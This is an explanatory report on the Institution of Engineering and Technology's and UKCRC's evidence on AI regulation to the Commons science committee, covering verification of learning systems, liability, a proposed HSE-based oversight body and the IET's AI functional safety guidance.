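# The Institution of Engineering and Technology's evidence on artificial intelligence to the Commons Science and Technology Committee

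## The institution, the committee and how written evidence is used

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) is a British professional society for engineers. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines how the government makes and uses science policy. The committee has twice received evidence on artificial intelligence from the IET or a group linked to it. In 2016, the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC), an expert panel that the IET co-sponsors, submitted evidence jointly with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to the inquiry into robotics and AI. UKCRC stated that it did not speak for the IET. The IET submitted its own evidence to the inquiry into the governance of AI, which ran from October 2022 to May 2024.

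The IET took its present form in 2006, when the Institution of Electrical Engineers merged with the Institution of Incorporated Engineers. It is a registered charity with over 157,000 members in 148 countries, according to the IET's *Our structure*, and makes about 30 submissions a year to the UK government and the EU. Volunteer experts sit on ten policy panels, on subjects from energy to healthcare, and work alongside paid policy staff. One stated purpose of a separate oversight committee is to increase the IET's influence over government policy. This is an ordinary aim for a professional body, but it is a reason to check any claim of influence against the Commons committee's own reports.

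IET members come to AI safety through their existing work designing and maintaining equipment that can kill people when it fails. The IET publishes the Wiring Regulations, the British rules for electrical installations, and awards the title of Chartered Engineer under licence. By 2022 its panels had also published on AI in healthcare and in safety-critical applications, according to the IET's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI) inquiry*.

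### The safety vocabulary

The evidence uses some terms from safety engineering that can be explained with the example of a factory robot. Suppose the robot has a light curtain, a row of beams that cuts its power when somebody steps through. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a control or protection system like this one working correctly. If the beams or the switch behind them fail, the arm keeps moving when somebody steps through. A solid fence also protects people, but it isn't an example of functional safety because nothing in it has to operate at the right moment.

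Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, such as a requirement that the arm stop within 200 milliseconds of a broken beam. Validation means checking that the specification meets the real need. If the arm can reach a person in 150 milliseconds, a light curtain that meets the 200-millisecond requirement passes verification but fails validation. Safety assurance is the wider job of producing evidence and argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, in a form that an outsider such as a regulator can examine.

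If the light curtain is replaced with a camera and a neural network trained on examples to recognise people, each of these jobs gets harder. Nobody has written a full specification of what a person looks like, so there is less to verify against. Engineers can measure how often the network misses somebody in a set of test images, but the result covers only the postures, clothing and lighting in that set. Someone still has to argue that the factory floor resembles the test images. Much of what engineers have to tell politicians about AI stems from this difficulty.

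### The committee and its two inquiries

The committee has changed its name twice since 2016. Before April 2023 it examined science policy across all departments and had a specific remit over one small body, the Government Office for Science, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Role* explains. After the government created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the Commons converted the committee into the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The chair and members stay in place in such a conversion, according to the Hansard Society's *What happens to Select Committees when Government Departments change?*. The same committee therefore asked for evidence on AI governance in 2022 and reported on it in 2023 under a new name.

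The committee has now regained its old name. In July 2026, after Andy Burnham became prime minister, the government announced that it would abolish DSIT and split its work among three departments (UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) gives the details). Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported in September that the Commons was about to restore the committee's earlier name and remit, and by November UK Parliament's *Scientific research funding* (2026) was calling it the Science and Technology Committee again. The House of Lords has a separate Science and Technology Committee, which runs its own inquiries and received neither of the two submissions.

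The government already had a policy on robotics when the 2016 inquiry began. Ministers had named robotics and autonomous systems one of "Eight Great Technologies" in 2012, and in 2015 they agreed to set up a leadership council for the field, as UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* records. The committee received 67 written submissions and published its report in October 2016.

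The governance inquiry opened on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee had received over 100 submissions when it published its interim report on 31 August 2023. It published its final report on 28 May 2024, which UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* lists as the inquiry's closing date.

### From call for evidence to government reply

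An inquiry usually starts with a call for evidence, in which the committee publishes the questions it wants answered. Anyone may respond, and nobody has to answer every question, according to guidance from the House of Commons (2022). The IET answered the first, second, fourth, fifth and sixth questions in the 2022 call, but not the third.

Those who submit written evidence are responsible for drafting it. The Commons advises them to be brief, keep to the inquiry's terms of reference and say what they would like the government or others to do. The IET drew on its earlier research and on AI experts among its members and contacts for its 2022 submission.

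The committee then decides whether to accept the submission as evidence. It can refuse, or accept the text but publish only part or none of it, for instance because the submission is very long or defames somebody. Committee staff give each accepted submission a reference made of letters for the inquiry and a number, such as ROB0021 for the UKCRC submission and GAI0021 for the IET's. Parliamentary privilege protects accepted evidence, so nobody can base a civil or criminal case against the author on it. Parliament publishes most accepted evidence permanently on its website.

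Members use the written evidence to decide what to ask and whom to invite. Some of the people and organisations that submit evidence then give oral evidence, answering MPs' questions at a hearing that is normally public. A committee can also call witnesses who have written nothing, and most inquiries attract far more submissions than there are seats at the hearings. At the end, the committee usually publishes a report with conclusions and recommendations, which lists everyone who sent evidence, whether or not they agree with the report.

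A committee cannot require anyone to act on its recommendations, but it can expect a reply. Official texts differ on how firm that expectation is. House of Commons guidance says in one place that the government "must" respond, and should do so within two months, but in another that it is only "expected" to respond. The Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), the rulebook for civil servants, says only that departments "should aim" to reply within two months. If they will be late, they should write to the committee with reasons and a likely date, and they should take more than six months only in exceptional circumstances.

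The government is strongly expected to reply to a committee's report within two months, but nobody can enforce this, and the government has no obligation to agree with the report. In June 2026, an MP complained in the Commons that the Department of Health and Social Care was two months overdue with its reply to a report on cosmetic procedures. The Deputy Speaker called the two-month limit a long-standing convention and said she had no power to compel a response, as Hansard's *Point of Order* (2026) records. In the AI governance inquiry, the committee published the government's reply to the interim report eleven weeks after the report itself.

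When Parliament dissolves before an election, committee members lose their places and inquiries stop. Civil servants keep working on any outstanding government reply, but the incoming ministers review the draft and may change it under Cabinet Office rules. The committee published its final report on AI governance two days before the 2024 dissolution.

### How often governments agree

In *Responding to House of Commons Departmental Select Committees*, Holden Bates, Goodwin and colleagues (2019) used official returns from 1985–86 to 2013–14 and found that 2,493 of the 2,723 reports that called for a response received one, or 91.6%. The count includes late and empty replies, and the researchers note that people who work with committees often complain of perfunctory answers.

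Agreement is much rarer. Departments formally accept about 40% of the recommendations that departmental select committees make, compared with nearly 90% of those made by the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending with the help of the National Audit Office. Both figures appear in a study by Elston and Zhang, two public policy researchers. They used fourteen official progress reports, up to November 2020, to track all 524 actions that the government had accepted from the Public Accounts Committee in 2010–12. Departments reported that they had implemented 93.7% of them.

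That number is based on what the departments themselves reported. Elston and Zhang did not have the resources to compare each request with what the government delivered, but they found signs of exaggeration. In one case, the Department of Health accepted a recommendation on personal budgets for social care that included a complaints process. It revised its timetable three times and then certified the action as complete, even though it had dropped the new appeal system it had promised.

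The Public Accounts Committee is also unusual because the Treasury shares its interest in value for money and publishes the progress reports. The science committee's recommendations on AI regulation have no comparable Treasury support or progress reports. The 40% figure is a better starting guess for them, though it is an average over many committees and subjects. Departments also find it easiest to accept recommendations to do what they already planned.

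### Four degrees of use

The government's reply concerns the committee's recommendations. Whether a particular submission had anything to do with those recommendations is a separate matter, and the report itself offers evidence of four kinds:

1. Listed as received. The sender's name and the reference number appear at the back of the report. This shows that the committee took the submission as evidence, and nothing about what anyone made of it.
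2. Cited in a footnote. The reference number supports a particular statement, often beside several others. Whoever drafted the passage thought the submission relevant to it.
3. Quoted or named in the text. The committee picked out this sender's words, or its name, when it could have left them in a footnote. It may have done so in order to disagree.
4. Matched by a recommendation. The committee asks the government for something that the submission had also asked for.

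Anyone can check a listing, a footnote or a quotation by opening the committee's report. Whether a recommendation matches a submission is a judgement by whoever compares the two documents, and a generous reader can find a match almost anywhere. A recommendation as general as "Government should provide clearer guidance" will match many submissions to any inquiry. A committee can also recommend exactly what a submission proposed without mentioning who sent it.

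Even a close match between a submission and a recommendation is weak evidence of influence when many witnesses made the same point. If thirty submissions out of a hundred call for a body to coordinate AI regulation and the committee recommends one, all thirty senders can show a match, but the committee would very likely have recommended the same thing even if one of them had not written. The committee may also have been leaning towards this before it read any submissions. In its 2022 call for evidence, it asked "which body or bodies should provide regulatory oversight" of AI, and that wording invites answers that name a body.

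The case for influence is stronger if few others made the proposal, if the committee's wording follows the submission's, or if a footnote beside the recommendation cites the submission. Even then the evidence is circumstantial, since committees deliberate in private. Influence can also be overlooked, because MPs draw on written evidence when they prepare questions. A point from an uncited submission can reach the report through a minister's answer at a hearing, and the footnote will then cite that answer.

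## The 2016 inquiry: a joint response from an expert panel

The IET sent no evidence of its own to the 2016 inquiry. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) lists the published evidence in 65 entries, none in the IET's name, which cover 67 submissions because two contributors wrote twice. The IET's link to the inquiry is ROB0021, a joint response from AAAI and UKCRC that the IET hosts on its website.

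AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is a learned society headquartered in California and had over 3,000 members at the time. The IET, the British Computer Society and the Council of Professors and Heads of Computing jointly sponsor UKCRC. UKCRC called its response independent and said it "does not necessarily reflect the official opinion or position" of the British Computer Society or the IET.

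Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds coordinated the response for AAAI, and Erol Gelenbe of Imperial College did so for UKCRC. Both were Fellows of the IET, but they consulted the members of AAAI and UKCRC and wrote for those bodies. It is therefore a mistake to quote ROB0021 as IET policy, although an easy one to make because the document is on the IET's website.

### People and money

The committee first asked about jobs and skills. AAAI and UKCRC expected AI to continue to perform extremely well in narrow fields for the short to medium term, with people still needed to combine systems, notice when one was given a task beyond its abilities and handle unusual cases. They also expected far fewer unskilled jobs over the coming decades, so everyone who wanted work would need a good education, including some understanding of what these systems cannot do.

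Their most specific point on skills was that there was a worldwide shortage of experts with PhDs in robotics and AI. Large technology companies were opening laboratories in the UK and competing with university departments for these experts by offering much higher salaries. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, was paying for doctoral training centres, but AAAI and UKCRC thought these would probably not meet demand. They didn't estimate how many more places the country needed.

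The answer to the second question, whether the UK was exploiting the technology, was one paragraph long. Germany had a national programme for smart manufacturing, while the short-term cost of software, hardware and training seemed to be holding British industry back. AAAI and UKCRC suggested looking at how other countries paid for such investments.

AAAI and UKCRC gave a longer answer to the third question, about research funding. British engineering research relied heavily on "catapults", centres where companies and researchers work together, usually on problems that industry brings. But most major developments in computing had started in research laboratories before industry saw a use for them. AAAI and UKCRC therefore proposed a mixed catapult, which would combine work driven by industry's needs with basic research. Start-ups and new products would then test the results.

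### Verification before regulation

The panel wanted basic research in several areas, including verification. It described the formal modelling and verification of robots and AI as "still very much in its infancy". It said engineers should be able to show, both logically and statistically, that a system is reliable, safe and ethically compliant before anyone deploys it. A logical demonstration is a mathematical proof that the software cannot do a particular thing. A statistical demonstration involves running the system many times and inferring from the results how often it will fail.

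AAAI and UKCRC called this verification work a prerequisite for informed certification and regulation, which in turn would affect whether the public accepted the technology. Without verification, an inspector would have to rely on the manufacturer's claim that a system was safe. AAAI and UKCRC added that systems which adapt, plan and learn would need new verification methods, and they welcomed an EPSRC-funded research network on the subject as a first step.

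### Why a system that keeps learning is hard to test

Jim Dowd, a Labour member of the committee, raised this problem at the first hearing, on 24 May 2016. Dowd said that very little ordinary software is free of faults, and asked how anyone could build adequate safeguards for software that keeps changing. Nick Jennings, who spoke for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, replied that engineers could now largely prove the important properties of software that stays the same, including safety (something bad never happens) and liveness (something good eventually does), if they were willing to invest in the tools. For adaptive systems in general, Jennings said, "we do not really know how to do" it. The exchange is in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016).

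Without a proof, engineers have to rely on trials, and they need a great many. As an illustration, take the factory robot whose camera and neural network recognise people, and suppose a regulator wants evidence that the camera misses a person less than once in 10,000 times. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a miss would be

(1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

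A camera with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 trials without a miss, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence. The chance drops to 5% only after about 30,000 trials, and it would be even lower for a camera with a worse failure rate. Engineers who see no misses in 30,000 trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If they plan a test that allows one miss, they need about 47,000 trials.

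At 1,000 trials a day, the shorter test takes a month. If the factory then changes its overalls and the manufacturer retrains the network on new pictures, the new version may miss people whom the old version caught, because retraining adjusts numbers throughout the network. The month of clean trials tested only the old version. Engineers can argue that the change was small and some of the old results still count, but unless they can support that argument, they need another 30,000 trials. If the network retrains itself every night, it changes before a month-long test can finish.

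The trials also have to be independent. Thirty thousand pictures of one worker at one angle provide little more evidence than a single picture. A manufacturer can make testing manageable by freezing the network while it is in service and repeating the trials at each planned update, but the network then cannot adapt between updates.

Stephen Muggleton, a professor at Imperial College who appeared for AAAI, told the committee that engineers needed a way to find which element of a learning system had failed, so that they could retrain it. Without that, Muggleton said, AI lacked the strength of other engineering technologies, though its ability to learn from errors was a potential strength. Such a method would help engineers repair known faults, but they would still need to test the repaired system for others.

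### Control, liability and superintelligence

The committee's fourth question covered social, legal and ethical issues. AAAI and UKCRC wanted people to monitor and oversee robots and AI in every application, including military ones. They saw "many arguments in favour" of a worldwide ban on completely autonomous weapons and on other safety-critical systems outside human control. They suggested that the UK call at the United Nations for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. They wrote that formal verification could partly compensate for the lack of human control, but that the difficulties were immense, particularly in distinguishing targets from everything else.

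The broader ban is hard to reconcile with the rest of their submission. A driverless car is a safety-critical system, and AAAI and UKCRC praised autonomous cars in the same answer as a way to reduce deaths on the roads. Whether the ban would cover such cars depends on what counts as human control, which they didn't define. Richard Moyes of Article 36, an organisation that campaigns against harmful weapons, told the committee that the word "meaningful" was there because people needed to debate this. A commander can choose the one object that a weapon will strike, or specify broad types of target and a large area and leave the weapon to find them. Both involve some human control, but in the second case the commander has little idea where the weapon will strike.

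AAAI and UKCRC raised the question of who would be liable if a robot did harm, but did not try to settle it. It might be the owner, the user, the designers, the standards bodies or the body that verified the robot. They were firmer about privacy, warning that large corporations might come to dominate the robots and sensors in homes and workplaces and exploit the personal data for their own gain. They thought preventing abuse would probably require legislation.

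The panel also thought that superintelligent AI was "many decades away", and that any danger from it was certainly distant. They argued that fifty years of exponential growth in hardware had not brought exponential growth in machine intelligence. They worried more about AI that was "too dumb". People had just watched Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, and might assume that everyday AI systems understood far more than they did.

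This forecast was made in spring 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT, and was based on a long period of slow progress. Even then, another witness, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, was less certain. He told the committee about several surveys of people who worked on AI. The average respondent expected an even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance within the 2020s. Human-level AI is a lower bar than superintelligence, so the two forecasts don't strictly conflict. But a 10% chance within fourteen years is a reason for a government to plan, and a government told that superintelligence was "many decades away" could ignore the matter.

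### What the committee used

The committee's report cites ROB0021 three times, most prominently in paragraph 39, which opens the discussion of verification. There the committee quotes the statement that it is critical to be able to test and validate systems before deployment. It credits the quotation to AAAI alone and mentions UKCRC only in the footnote, so readers of the main text cannot connect the quotation with the British panel, let alone the IET.

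In paragraph 43 the committee observes that AI systems rarely give a reason for their decisions, and the footnote cites only ROB0021. AAAI and UKCRC had written that very few systems could explain their reasoning, and that research on this was critical for uses that affect health and safety.

The third citation is a "see also" in paragraph 65, where the committee quotes Cotton-Barratt's view that Britain leads the world in research on the implications of AI. The cited evidence is only loosely related to this view. Cotton-Barratt meant institutes that study the long-term effects of very powerful AI, whereas AAAI and UKCRC had said that British scientists and engineers were well placed to oversee the ethics of robots, and thought superintelligence was the wrong thing to worry about.

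The verification quotation is the best evidence that the submission was useful to the committee, although the committee had plenty of other support on this point. In the next paragraph it cites an EPSRC robotics network, the government's innovation agency Innovate UK and David Lane of Heriot-Watt University, all on the difficulty of verifying systems that change after deployment. The committee then put verification and validation first in its list of issues needing continuing attention. But it did not recommend any funding for verification research, which AAAI and UKCRC had wanted.

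On skills, the committee used other people's written evidence, including submissions from the trade association techUK and a robotics special interest group, but it quoted Muggleton's remark that companies like DeepMind were "hoovering up quality people". Muggleton saw this as encouraging, because Imperial's graduates used to go into finance and more were now staying on for postgraduate work. ROB0021 had presented the same hiring as competition that universities were poorly placed to win. The committee raised that worry too, but cited an editorial in *Nature* for it.

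The committee made no recommendation on the proposed weapons ban, though it described the debate, mostly through Article 36 and other contributors. It called for a national robotics strategy with financial support, and for a national institute or catapult. AAAI and UKCRC had also asked for more robotics funding, but the idea for the institute came from Research Councils UK and Innovate UK.

### Too soon to regulate

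The committee concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but that careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social issues should begin immediately. This is compatible with ROB0021, since a regulator cannot write informed rules for certifying learning systems if engineers do not yet know how to verify them. But AAAI and UKCRC had not asked for a delay, and the committee took its arguments for caution from others. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, warned against "too much red tape" at the wrong time, and techUK feared that over-regulation would stifle innovation.

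Others were keener on rules. Innovate UK reported that researchers and companies were asking for legal and ethical governance so that they could plan around it. Mike Wilson of the robot manufacturer ABB complained that standards and legal frameworks were not keeping up with the technology. The IET called for legislation in its own evidence in 2022.

### The proposed AI commission

The committee's main recommendation on governance was to set up a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would establish principles for the development and use of AI and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit it. It would include engineers, computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and members of the public.

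The committee took the idea of a commission from joint evidence by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute, which all work on long-term risks. These groups modelled their proposal on the inquiry that Mary Warnock led into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. Future Advocacy made the same suggestion, and the innovation foundation Nesta had separately argued for a "Machine Intelligence Commission". Jennings had also praised the Warnock model at the hearing, but AAAI and UKCRC had not proposed a commission.

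The Turing Institute's chief executive, Alan Wilson, wrote to the committee on 21 October 2016 that the institute would welcome the chance to lead the commission's creation if the recommendation went ahead. Tech Monitor described the letter as a big step towards an AI ethics board, but creating one depended on the government. The government's reply came out on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament, about five weeks after the usual two-month limit.

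Ministers did not set up the commission. According to the committee's 2018 report on algorithms, they replied that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the subject. In a statement from the Royal Society (2017), the chairs of that joint project, Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, welcomed the government's signal that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation. The committee found that the project's report, published in June 2017, covered important principles of data protection but did not address algorithms more generally, which left much of the proposed commission's work undone.

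In November 2017 the government announced the nearest thing to a commission, a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that would review how the country governed data and AI and advise ministers. It is unclear how much the 2016 report influenced this, because the government had already agreed to a Council of Data Ethics in reply to the committee's earlier inquiry into big data. Ministers promised to put the centre on a statutory footing, and the committee asked them to make it report to Parliament every year.

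By February 2024 the centre was a directorate supporting DSIT, and the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The announcement, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, focused on the unit's role in developing tools to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. Eleven months later the unit closed its blog, announcing in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that its work would move into the Government Digital Service and a new AI Opportunities Unit. Ian Murray, then a DSIT minister, confirmed the split in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). After DSIT was abolished, the AI minister moved to the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

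## The IET's 2022 submission: law, a regulator and safety guidance

The IET's 2022 submission (GAI0021), which is only a few pages long, asked for legislation six years after the committee judged it too soon for sector-wide rules. The IET wanted the law to settle who is responsible for AI systems, how to punish misuse and which data developers may use. It also wanted a new oversight body, and government money for a trusted institution to write safety guidance.

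The IET's web pages give different dates for the submission. *Governance of artificial intelligence inquiry (2022)* gives 24 October, while *Governance of artificial intelligence inquiry* (2022) gives 24 November as the date the comments went to the committee. November is more likely, because the inquiry had been open for only four days on 24 October and the deadline, according to UK Parliament, was 25 November. Both dates are before the release of ChatGPT, and the submission does not mention large language models.

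### Two features of AI and two gaps in the law

The IET started from *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, a policy paper that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) had published in July 2022. DCMS named two characteristics of AI that existing regulation might not handle well, but declined to give a single definition of AI. "Adaptiveness" means that a system learns from data, so people often cannot explain its output. "Autonomy" means that a system can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuous control.

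DCMS was mainly worried that adaptive systems are hard to explain. The IET pointed out a different problem. Because these systems learn from data, their developers need to know which data they may use. The IET said that many organisations do not understand their legal obligations, and that the position is particularly unclear for publicly accessible data that comes without terms and conditions. Suppose the maker of the factory robot's camera finds 50,000 photographs of people at work on public websites. Training on them would expose the network to more kinds of clothing and posture, which should make it safer. A cautious company that cannot tell whether this is legal will leave the photographs out.

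The second gap, over liability, arises because the machine acts autonomously. If somebody operates a machine carelessly and injures a colleague, the colleague can sue for negligence. But if the camera fails to recognise a worker and the arm hits them, the supervisor may have done everything correctly. The worker must then find someone else who was careless, perhaps the robot's manufacturer or the company that trained the network, and may struggle to show which of them caused the failure.

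DCMS had proposed a principle that liability "must always rest with an identified or identifiable legal person". Under this principle, a company could not blame the computer, but either the manufacturer or the user could still be liable. DCMS noted that the Law Commission had recommended moving responsibility for self-driving vehicles from the driver towards manufacturers and operators. The IET wanted similar clarity for AI in general, but did not say who should be responsible.

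In workplaces, the gap is smaller than the submission suggests. Anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work already has a legal duty to ensure that it is safe. This duty covers AI software, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. Suppliers must do whatever testing is necessary, though they have to devise the tests themselves. Regulators and the criminal courts enforce the duty, however, and a prosecution is not a claim for compensation.

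### Would clearer law speed up innovation?

The IET argued that legal clarity would give companies the confidence to develop AI in the UK. DCMS agreed that uncertainty was holding companies back. It cited a survey in which 70% of businesses wanted more information to help them navigate the law on data, and described a hypothetical start-up that avoided the legal and financial advice sectors because it couldn't predict the cost of compliance. The Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine told the committee that the lack of AI-specific standards was causing uncertainty in healthcare.

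They disagreed about the remedy. DCMS thought AI was changing too quickly for "rigid, inflexible requirements", and that a fixed list of risks could soon become outdated. It proposed six principles without statutory force, which existing regulators would interpret for their own sectors. It saw no need for legislation yet but did not rule it out.

The evidence on this is inconclusive. Businesses that want more information might be satisfied with good guidance, and the start-up example is imaginary, so it isn't evidence. DCMS also cited Meta, which blamed unclear rules when it shut down Facebook's facial recognition system in 2021. A clear rule might have let Meta continue, or it might have banned the system. Clear rules only help developers who can work with them, and the IET didn't say what the rule on openly accessible data should be.

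The IET's later work gives some support to the worry about early rules. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) says that the processes in existing safety standards do not address AI and have deterred engineers from using it. Those standards prescribe methods that suit conventional software. A law that makes the manufacturer liable for certain injuries prescribes no method, so a new kind of network would not make it out of date. It could still slow innovation if manufacturers thought the liability too heavy. But legislating too early is riskier for technical requirements than for the rules on liability and data that the IET wanted from Parliament.

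### An oversight body, possibly inside HSE

The proposed body would coordinate guidance on good practice and impose sanctions for misuse. The IET suggested that it could be set up and funded within the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace health and safety.

In its submission, the IET says little about why existing regulators could not manage alone. It gave two reasons in *AI regulation*, its 2023 response to the government's white paper. Regulators of different industries might issue contradictory guidance, and some industries might have no obvious regulator. Regulators' powers also differ. DCMS noted that the Information Commissioner's Office can fine organisations for breaking data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine them for breaking equality law.

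The IET recommended HSE for its "track record of excellence, impartiality, credibility and accountability", but gave no examples. The law that HSE enforces is a better argument. HSE explains that most of this law sets goals without prescribing how to meet them, so it applies to AI as it does to any other technology. Employers must assess the risks of AI that affects health and safety at work, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also oversees the safety of machinery that manufacturers supply to workplaces. It has since studied about 250 cases of AI in the industries it regulates, including the control of robots and the monitoring of workers, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*.

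The main difficulty is HSE's remit, which covers AI where it affects health and safety at work and in the supply of workplace equipment. Many of the harms that people worry about fall outside that remit. A bank may refuse somebody credit because of an error in the data its model uses, a benefits office may stop a payment after software wrongly flags a claim, or a recruitment system may mark down women. HSE inspectors' experience of judging whether a guard will stop a robot arm in time does little to prepare them to judge whether a lender's formula discriminates. Even the IET's example of a decision that needs explaining, the refusal of a public service, falls outside HSE's usual work.

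Parliament could give HSE a much wider remit, but HSE would then need experts in finance, welfare and discrimination, and its sanctions could overlap with those of other regulators. Alternatively, the new body could deal only with physical safety. That would suit HSE well, but somebody else would have to coordinate the rest. The IET did not define "misuse", so it is hard to tell which approach it had in mind. It offered HSE as only one option, so these objections count more against placing the oversight body there than against having one.

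### Standards and Approved Codes of Practice

The IET suggested that the safety guidance could take the form of standards from the British Standards Institution (BSI) or Approved Codes of Practice from HSE. BSI standards set out agreed good practice and are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. *The Institution of Engineering and Technology's position statement on AI* notes that existing standards cover how to develop a product and hand it over but include little on how to assess whether the finished product is safe and effective, a gap that BSI standards could fill.

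The submission describes both forms as "not legally binding", but Approved Codes of Practice have what HSE (2024) calls a "special legal status". Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, failing to follow a code is not an offence in itself. But if prosecutors charge a company with breaking a health and safety law that the code covers, and prove that the company did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat that part of the case as proved unless the company satisfies the court that it complied with the law in some other way.

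Suppose HSE had approved a code under which factories should repeat 30,000 trials whenever they retrained the robot's camera. A factory retrains the camera but skips the trials, and the arm injures a worker. In a prosecution for failing to keep the workplace safe, the factory would have to show that it had achieved the same safety by other means, perhaps with a light curtain that cut the power independently. If the 30,000 trials had appeared only in a BSI standard, the prosecution could still cite the standard as evidence of good practice, but section 17 would not require the factory to prove anything.

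An approved code also protects companies that follow it. HSE says they will be doing enough to comply with the law on the matters the code covers, but it says only that those who follow its ordinary guidance will "normally" be doing enough. An approved code is therefore the more valuable of the IET's two suggestions for a company that wants legal certainty.

The two can also be combined. Section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets HSE approve all or part of a code written by someone else, so it could in principle approve a suitable BSI document. HSE must first consult and obtain the Secretary of State's consent. It can approve codes only as guidance on health and safety law, so it could not use one to regulate credit scoring.

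Because an approved code has this effect in court, a bad one would do more damage than a bad standard. If HSE chose the wrong tests, companies would have to carry them out or be ready to prove that their own were as good. HSE's plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how the law applies to AI, but no approved code on AI.

### The ten pillars

As a starting point for the guidance, the IET offered its own two-page paper from earlier in 2022, the IET's *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*. The paper is a summary for people deciding whether to use AI in safety-related systems, and it covers ten "pillars":

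1. Data. The data must be independent, reliable, diverse and comprehensive enough for the safety system to perform as required.
2. Legal and ethical considerations. Guidance should cover privacy, accountability, transparency, fairness, human control and human values.
3. Learning. Engineers should choose a learning technique that suits the problem and the available data.
4. Verification and validation. Current techniques give less assurance for AI than for traditional software, so some engineers set safety limits within which the AI must operate.
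5. Security. Engineers must protect the system from design through to retirement, because an insecure system cannot be safe.
6. Algorithmic behaviours. Engineers should ask whether the type of algorithm is appropriate, whether anyone can explain its output, and whether it is resilient and helps them to identify failures.
7. Human factors. Organisations will probably need to rethink how they manage the human side of safety, and people must still oversee the system.
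8. Dynamic hazards and safety arguments. Engineers should study how the whole system behaves, including how people interact with it, because examining the parts separately can miss hazards.
9. Maintenance and operation. Operators need to know whether incoming data comes from normal use, a fault or an attack, and to notice when it drifts. They must also keep the system's dataset confidential during maintenance.
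10. Specification. Engineers should write detailed safety requirements at the concept stage.

The fourth and tenth pillars seem to conflict, since the paper says AI software is too complex for detailed requirements and then asks for a detailed specification. One way to reconcile them is to specify the whole machine but not the network within it. Engineers can require the robot arm to stop before it reaches anyone without defining what a person looks like. They still have to show that the camera will detect people reliably enough to meet that requirement.

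This brief list covers what an engineer should think about, but not how much evidence is enough. The IET promised a more detailed version "soon", and in 2023 expected to publish it late that year. The guidance appeared in 2024 as *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, with funding from the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, Dstl. Its first pillar, hazard analysis and risk assessment, replaces the one on dynamic hazards. The specification pillar now includes the system's architecture, and the verification pillar includes assurance.

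The new guidance is more practical. For hazard analysis, it gives a set of prompts for engineers to apply to each function, such as "none", "too late" and "part of". For the robot's camera, "none" would mean that it misses a worker completely, and "too late" would mean that it recognises the worker after the arm has started to swing. "Part of" might mean that it sees only a hand showing from behind a stack of boxes. The team then works out what would happen in each case. The guidance suggests including a data scientist, who may know of ways AI can fail that the rest of the team has not encountered.

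The IET now says that many systems will need a protective layer of fixed rules around the AI, which it compares to a safety jacket. The factory could use the camera to slow the arm when people come near, but keep the light curtain to cut the power regardless of the camera's output. Engineers could then base most of the safety argument on the light curtain, which they know how to verify, and largely avoid having to verify a neural network. This approach does not help where the AI has to perform the safety function itself, for instance because no simpler sensor can do the job.

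HSE still could not simply approve the 2024 guidance as a code. According to the IET's *Industry insight*, the guidance is written for senior managers who aren't specialists. The guidance itself says that following it alone may not be enough to comply with the law, and that there is no generally agreed body of knowledge on how to assure the safety of AI. If that was still true in 2024, a binding technical code would have been premature when the IET wrote to the committee in 2022. Other safety specialists have at least noticed the guidance. *Characterisation of AI*, on the website of the nuclear regulator ONR, lists it among relevant industry and government reports.

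### Telling a refused applicant what to change

On transparency, the IET wanted organisations to disclose where, when and how they use AI, and to explain how it works in terms people can understand. It suggested that when an AI system refuses somebody a service, the organisation could tell them the smallest difference in their circumstances that would have led to approval.

Imagine that a council offers interest-free loans for home repairs and scores each applicant. An applicant gets one point for every £1,000 of annual income and four points for every year at their current address, and loses two points for every bill they missed in the past year. The council approves scores of 40 or more. Somebody with an income of £28,000, two years at their address and one missed bill scores

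28 + (4 × 2) − (2 × 1) = 34

and is six points short. Without the missed bill, they would have scored 36, which is still too low. An income of £34,000 would have been enough, and so would another 18 months at the same address. Either answer is more useful than a bare refusal. The method also works when nobody can explain the model's reasoning, because the council can keep changing the details of the application and running the model again until the result changes.

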